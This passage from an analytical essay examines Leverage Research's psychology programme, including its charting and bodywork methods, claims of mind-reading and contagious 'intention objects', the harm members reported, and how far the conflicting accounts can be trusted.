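People using this procedure can mistake a mood for a belief. Brennan describes how someone briefly irritated with their partner might belief-report not loving them and end the relationship. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of the people who try this don't love their partner, and that 90 per cent of those people feel resistance when they say "I love my partner". Suppose 15 per cent of the others feel it too, because of a recent quarrel or because a trainer is watching. Someone who feels resistance then has only a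 24 per cent chance of not loving their partner. If they break up anyway, the trainer may take the breakup as confirmation, since Anders lists predicted changes in behaviour among the ways to check a chart.

Anders also reports that investigators could sometimes change what a person belief-reported just by changing their own intention. He says this was fairly easy to spot when the beliefs were conscious. But a trainer who expects to find resentment may find it because he expects it, and the person he is examining may then sincerely accept that it was there all along.

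Some members felt charting had helped them a great deal. Nevin Freeman, the fifth employee, used to feel uncomfortable walking past strangers. He and a colleague attributed the feeling to his beliefs about how society labels some people creepy, and discussed those beliefs until he felt them change. He told Laurenson that a wave of calm followed and that he became noticeably less anxious in public. Another researcher charted her beliefs about her cluster headaches in 2016, and said in 2024 that she no longer lost days to them. Both may well have benefited, but their relief doesn't show that the beliefs they identified had caused their problems. Talking about a fear for hours with a sympathetic colleague can help even if the explanation is wrong, and headaches can improve for many reasons.

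The summary lists six rules that the mind supposedly follows, including that people always believe their basic goals will be achieved. Anders writes that the research found no violations. He predicts that when future researchers briefly examine apparent counterexamples, these will turn out "to not actually be counterexamples". A rule may survive such examinations because it is true, or because the examiner keeps looking until he finds a belief that makes the case fit the rule, which is easier with a chart of several hundred boxes to search.

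### From large effects to reading minds

Tyler Alterman had worked in psychology laboratories before he joined Leverage, and he valued randomised trials. On a walk around 2014, Anders asked him to imagine taking a pill and floating off the ground for five minutes, then taking a second pill with the same result. Would he need a trial to believe that the pills made him float? Alterman and others concluded that they could skip many of the usual scientific procedures by looking for very large effects.

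The argument is sound for a pill that makes people float, because people never float otherwise. It works much less well for crying, shaking or feeling transformed, which can also result from expectation, exhaustion or watching other people do the same. Even when these effects are large, researchers need a comparison to find out what caused them.

In 2015 a funder introduced Leverage's staff to an energy healer. Alterman expected nonsense, but when she waved her hands around him, he shook and fell into something like a trance. When he came round, his most reserved colleagues were weeping. Two years later, the same funder sent them a teacher of bodywork, the practice of touching or pressing the body to bring about a change. Researchers combined this with charting. Emily Crotteau, who was reputed to be especially good at it, would touch a person and describe beliefs or images she sensed while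 a colleague drew the chart. Some researchers came to think they could do this without touching.

Anders recalls a session in which he put his hand on someone and vividly imagined a warehouse with packages moving on conveyor belts. When he described it, Crotteau and another colleague exclaimed that they had found the warehouse too. The match would be striking if all three had written down what they saw before speaking and someone had counted the images that didn't match. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether one of them had mentioned a warehouse earlier or whether their descriptions grew more alike as they talked.

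The methods also made it easier for people to agree without making their conclusions more accurate. When two people got different readings of someone's mind, one of them could often identify a "lens element", a concept supposedly stuck in the other's attention. The researchers then removed it, and the two readings became more similar. *Summary of Leverage Introspection Research* presents this as a way to reduce error, but it would do that only if the person who made the correction was right. Otherwise, the other person had just adopted a mistaken reading, and their agreement was not independent evidence for it.

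### One building for work, home and therapy

Many of the staff lived in a four-storey building on Lake Merritt in Oakland. Leverage's leaders controlled their housing, and foreign employees needed their jobs to keep their visas. According to Brennan, Leverage also provided meals and transport and handled people's mail. Researchers usually found their friends and partners inside the group, and some felt helpless in the wider world after they left.

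The people who worked on an employee's mind could also affect her position at work. Brennan describes trainers who broke a colleague down in a six-hour debugging session and then couldn't sleep because of panic attacks that their own debugging had caused. James Dama, a chemical physicist, joined in 2017 to work in a start-up incubator, but it soon fell apart and he moved to the psychology programme, where he was in a relationship with one of his superiors. If a manager is also an employee's therapist or lover, he may risk his position at work or their relationship by rejecting her reading of his mind.

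Cathleen, Leverage's former head of operations, describes a less open form of this problem in an account she published in December 2021. People she had supported for years began to judge her harshly, and she never learned why. They sometimes hinted at things her trainers had come to believe about her mind, but never stated them. Unlike a researcher who hears an unfair criticism in a doom circle, she couldn't correct the diagnosis because nobody would tell her what it was. She also recalled an adviser's suggestion that people need five pieces of praise for every criticism, and doubted this would have been possible in a project where people were so dedicated to finding flaws in themselves and one another.

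Anders and three others held the title of "master" and had the most influence over the methods. Colleagues found it hard to give them negative feedback, so they heard the least criticism of how they used those methods. One former employee thought the title created a blind spot about people's character.

Leverage took secrecy seriously. During a training programme in 2015, Anders told long-standing staff to keep certain information from the trainees who lived with them, and told the trainees to try to find it out. The staff managed to keep it secret. Research groups usually kept their work secret even from one another, so the more sensible groups couldn't easily check the others. The rules were partly meant to protect real secrets, such as lists of donors, and to prepare for possible interest from intelligence services. Someone writing in *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research*, a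 LessWrong discussion, visited for a couple of months in 2014 and did not encounter a non-disclosure agreement, although practices may have changed later.

Leverage's researchers mostly ruled out work on artificial intelligence early because they thought nobody could do it safely, but they still hoped to find a way to save the world by understanding people. Brennan reports that they felt like some of the most important people who had ever lived. The visitor recalls a plan to become people like Elon Musk and then take over the world, and workweeks of about 80 hours. To someone who believes their work could save the world, leaving can feel like giving up on humanity, and slowing down can feel nearly as bad.

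Staff knew that such a group could go wrong, and they repeatedly watched a video called "How to Start a Cult" so they would notice the warning signs. Leverage also told recruits that its methods appeared to cause shaking, severe depression, paranoia and nightmares, and asked whether they understood. This was more candid than many employers would be, but it may have made later injuries look normal. When Dama moved in and heard screaming through the walls, colleagues assured him this was a standard result of the psychology programme.

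### The meeting on 4 July 2018

By 2018 employees described themselves as "taken out" when they couldn't work because they were still recovering from a bodywork session. They used "emergency" for a colleague who was screaming or convulsing and might need hours or days of help. On 4 July Crotteau called a meeting about safety. She had listed the harms she knew of, including fever, nausea, fear, exhaustion and bad headaches. Her colleagues added panic attacks, paralysis, rashes, ringing in the ears and unpleasant images that would not go away.

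The open discussion worked as it should. Each person had seen part of the problem, and together they found it was worse than any of them had known. Crotteau recommended slowing the research down.

Soon afterwards Anders rebuked her. She remembers him suggesting that she had done something bad by making people less willing to experiment. Anders told Laurenson that he believed Crotteau and her friends, including Dama, were trying to "monopolize" bodywork. Both accounts may be honest, and they differ mainly about his reasons. Neither reason bears on whether bodywork was making people ill, since Crotteau's list of symptoms could have been complete and correct even if she had wanted a monopoly.

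Laurenson thinks money was part of the reason. In 2017 Anders had promised the investor Peter Thiel that Leverage would find or create ten masters within three years, and bodywork impressed funders quickly. Her interpretation would explain why a warning about side effects was so unwelcome. Anders could have slowed the research, but he was also one of its subjects and may have been in a poor position to judge it. In April 2018 colleagues had learned that he was having a secret relationship with an employee with whom he practised bodywork. He now calls this the worst thing he has done, and says that his own reasoning "did not work nearly as well" in that period, perhaps because of the psychological experiments.

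Crotteau considered leaving, but she expected things to get worse and didn't want to abandon her colleagues. She later suggested that Leverage stop hiring, but it continued. On 16 August, new and long-standing staff met to discuss whether they were dealing with magic, and she cried while the newcomers tried to take it in.

### A test with a wall

Around this time, some researchers were trying to read information from one another while standing several feet apart with a hand raised. Freeman asked them to run a simple experiment in which one person would either stand behind a wall or not, and another would say whether anyone was there. His colleagues brought him examples instead, and he could always think of some other way they might have got the information.

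The test would have been easy to run. If someone tossed a coin before each of 20 trials to decide whether the hidden person would be there, a reader who was only guessing would get 15 or more right about 2 per cent of the time. A good score would have justified a larger test, and a score near ten would have counted against this particular claim, though believers could have replied that a wall blocks the signal or that doubt spoils it. Laurenson doesn't describe anyone running such a test.

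Freeman was a respected colleague who knew the researchers well and thought charting had helped him, so they had no reason to dismiss him as a hostile outsider. But he mostly worked on other projects, and the researchers could build on their results without first satisfying him. He still believes they were investigating something real and would probably have tested their theories properly if the work had continued.

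Anders's 2024 summary lists the ability to read others' beliefs, first through touch and then without it, as one of ten central findings. He favours the explanation that people constantly communicate a great deal without words and can learn to notice it. Faces and posture do reveal a lot, but they would not explain readings through a wall. Anders concedes that the existing data aren't solid enough evidence for his claims, and he invites others to repeat the work.

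### Contagious objects

Researchers had begun to call certain things they perceived in their minds "intention objects", especially ones that seemed to have a will of their own. Some thought "demon" was a better word. In the second half of 2018, members of at least two subgroups decided that these objects could pass from person to person. Months of suspicion followed, a period many now call the Intention War.

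Tee Barnett's subgroup told him he was picking up objects and passing them on like germs. He says his colleagues claimed to sense this whether or not he could sense anything himself. They asked him to stop seeing a good friend. He refused and left the subgroup, although he had found its short group meditations surprisingly helpful.

Barnett had no way to show that he was clean, because feeling an object would prove his colleagues right and feeling nothing would mean he was failing to notice it. In another case, three women had similar nightmares about being sexually harmed by a figure that resembled someone in the group. Crotteau and others wondered whether that person was unconsciously causing the dreams, and spoke to them about it. Afterward, everyone was unsure whether to ask the person to look deeper into their own mind or to stop questioning them.

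Dama, who had experience modelling diseases, tried to bring order to the panic by gathering representatives from the main subgroups to share evidence and agree on terms. They concluded that the objects attacked particular emotional weaknesses, and that people could gain immunity by working on theirs. No result could disprove this theory, because anyone who stayed well could be called immune and anyone who got worse could be said to have a remaining weakness. Following it also meant that frightened people went back to searching their minds for flaws, which may have been helping to make them ill. A simpler explanation is that fear was spreading among exhausted people who lived together and expected to have symptoms.

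Barnett points out that sceptics and believers could hardly negotiate. Someone who thinks he might catch a disease will keep his distance, which will insult anyone who thinks the disease is imaginary. Brennan heard that by then, even deciding whose turn it was to pick up the groceries meant working around people's beliefs about demons.

In mid-2019 Anders, the founder, spoke to a leader of the psychology programme who seemed worn down and miserable. A year earlier a room full of staff had been unable to slow the project down, but on 30 June Anders ended it in an afternoon, telling the assembled staff that Leverage no longer fulfilled its function. In tears, he took down the wall photographs that showed everyone's place in the organisation. Crotteau thought he was announcing a restructuring, and many people didn't believe the project was over until they had to return their keys.

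Many former members of the psychology programme now coach private clients, so some of its methods are still in use. Dama still has panic attacks severe enough to stop him driving, and neither he nor Crotteau feels fully recovered.

### Accounts that disagree

Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, gave the first detailed public account in October 2021, in an essay of more than 8,000 words. She described months of near-constant terror that others would invade her mind. On most nights for months, she prayed for hours to get rid of demons she felt she had caught from colleagues. She reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress. She is the best source on what she felt, but she belonged to a different working group from Crotteau and Dama and couldn't see everything that happened elsewhere.

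Former colleagues have expressed support for her while disputing details. They agree that people used the word "séance", for example, but say she misrepresented the activity. One member of her own working group says many of her specific claims were "diametrically opposed" to what they think happened. The published evidence isn't enough to resolve this conflict.

Other insiders remember Leverage much more favourably. The same month, an anonymous former employee wrote that an earlier critical post did not match their experience at all. Cathleen wrote the most detailed defence of the project. She believed that its untrained researchers had discovered a remarkable amount about the mind, though she also described exhaustion and conflict. These accounts don't necessarily contradict Curzi's. Brennan's interviewees said that some research groups stayed basically normal to the end while others became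 abusive, and the secrecy between groups would have kept people in the normal ones from knowing about the abuse.

Anonymous authors have their own reasons to be unfair, but Leverage's critics also had reasons to stay anonymous. The visitor from 2014 had criticised Leverage anonymously for years. About a week before joining the discussion of Curzi's essay, they began to comment more openly and immediately received an email saying that Anders had guessed who had written an earlier post. The visitor confirmed some of what Curzi wrote and found the rest plausible, but had left long before the talk of demons began.

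Anders, Leverage's founder, led its own inquiry, which published its findings in 2022. It attributed many of the bad experiences to "a complex, emotionally intense, and unusual project" and to the difficulty of psychological self-improvement. This explanation leaves out the decisions that made the project so intense. Crotteau and Dama took part hoping the inquiry would hold people accountable, and they now say it whitewashed what happened. Anders was poorly placed to judge whether he had been wrong to rebuke Crotteau.

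Laurenson's investigation, published in her newsletter, *Solar Light*, on 1 July 2026, draws on the widest range of named sources. In *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'*, Laurenson (2026) discloses that she recorded 16 interviews with Anders and is a close friend of Dama, one of her main sources. She gave a toast at his wedding to Crotteau. She also did a small amount of paid work on a coaching programme that Crotteau and Barnett developed, and she believes she has perceived intention objects herself. She withdrew the article from *New York Magazine*, partly because she thought its version would be subtly hostile to Leverage, and hired fact-checkers herself.

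These ties probably got people to talk to Laurenson who would have refused anyone else, and may have made her more sympathetic to their view of events. The article includes much that embarrasses Anders, so it is not a defence of the group. Fact-checkers could confirm a date or ask both people about a conversation, but they couldn't establish what Anders said to Crotteau in 2018 if nobody recorded it. Laurenson also notes that fact-checking can't protect against problems of framing.

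One of her arguments for taking intention objects seriously is weaker than it looks. She reports that a 2023 book from Internal Family Systems, a school of therapy that treats the mind as made up of parts, describes methods very similar to those one Leverage subgroup devised in 2018. She infers that the two groups developed them independently, because they seem to have shared no staff. But Leverage had been using ideas from Internal Family Systems for years, so the similarity may come from a common source.

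The sources also conflict about whether anyone had a psychotic break. Curzi wrote that she believed at least one person had a "full-on psychic break". Laurenson contacted the person Curzi most likely meant, who denied it and said that communicating strangely was normal in the programme at the time. The person's boss said they had done their job normally throughout. Laurenson found little evidence of psychotic breaks and noted that nobody had claimed a professional diagnosis.

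Her finding counts against Curzi's claim but doesn't refute it. She had to guess whom Curzi meant, because Curzi declined to talk to her. The absence of a diagnosis shows little in a group that usually handled its own emergencies. Someone who had been ill might not recognise it or want to say so, and a boss may have reasons to remember things going well. On the other hand, if everyone was talking about demons, Curzi could easily have mistaken a healthy colleague for a psychotic one. The claim remains unproven, but the evidence of panic attacks, terror and lasting distress is much stronger, because several people describe their own experience, and even *Summary of Leverage Introspection Research* says that learning to read other minds can be "deeply disturbing".

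Outsiders have seen little sign of the discoveries that were meant to justify all this. In *Crying Through the Walls*, Morris concludes that the work produced nothing of genuine intellectual value, and says that nobody there had trained in psychology. The second claim is too strong if Alterman's laboratory work counts as training. In 2022 Anders bet a sceptic $100, payable to charity, that by October 2032 a paper based mainly on the work before 2019 would have at least 100 citations from people who never worked for Leverage. The bet is an outside test of the research, though citations measure influence better than truth.

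### Outside goals and other explanations

Brennan contrasts groups that had outside goals with groups absorbed in psychology, and the same contrast appeared within Leverage. The team that built Reserve, a cryptocurrency company, functioned better than the teams that spent ten hours at a time debugging one another. Brennan asked people from several rationalist groups what they had done all day. Someone from a troubled group recalled ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let down one's comrades, while someone from a healthier group had learned to drive and found a first programming job.

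But the psychology programme also had an outside goal, since Anders had promised Thiel ten masters in three years. Such a goal protects a group only if false beliefs make the group fail at it. This promise seems to have made matters worse, because a dramatic demonstration could please a funder even if the theory behind it was false.

The difference could also come from who joined each team. People with painful problems may have chosen psychology because they wanted help, while steadier people chose to start companies. Dama's case counts against this as a full explanation, because he came for the start-up incubator and moved to psychology only after it collapsed. But he had suffered from terrifying nightmares long before he arrived, and he hoped the methods would cure them. Leverage also disliked firing people and moved those who fit badly between groups, which may have concentrated vulnerable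 or difficult people in some teams.

Brennan's interviewees mostly blamed the beliefs, and said that isolation and group dynamics only made things worse. They may be right that sincere belief explains the strange behavior. But a belief in contagious demons is easier to acquire when everyone you live with shares it and you rarely meet anyone who doesn't, a condition Lifton called milieu control. People who pride themselves on taking ideas seriously may also prefer blaming an idea to blaming loneliness or fear. The interviewees also insisted that Leverage had no single wrongdoer. Laurenson's account doesn't contradict this, but it gives more weight to Anders's decisions.

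Members also differed in how easily they could leave. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many people from troubled groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same group, and that one of the main differences is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. This could explain much of the contrast between the teams if those who built companies had better prospects elsewhere, but nobody has published data that would test this. Researchers could compare people from the same subgroup to see whether those with savings, outside friends and secure visas fared better. If they did, Leverage might have protected its members by separating their housing from their jobs, even without changing its research.

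But money and a place to go would not have been enough for everyone to leave. Crotteau says she stayed because she thought her colleagues were in danger.
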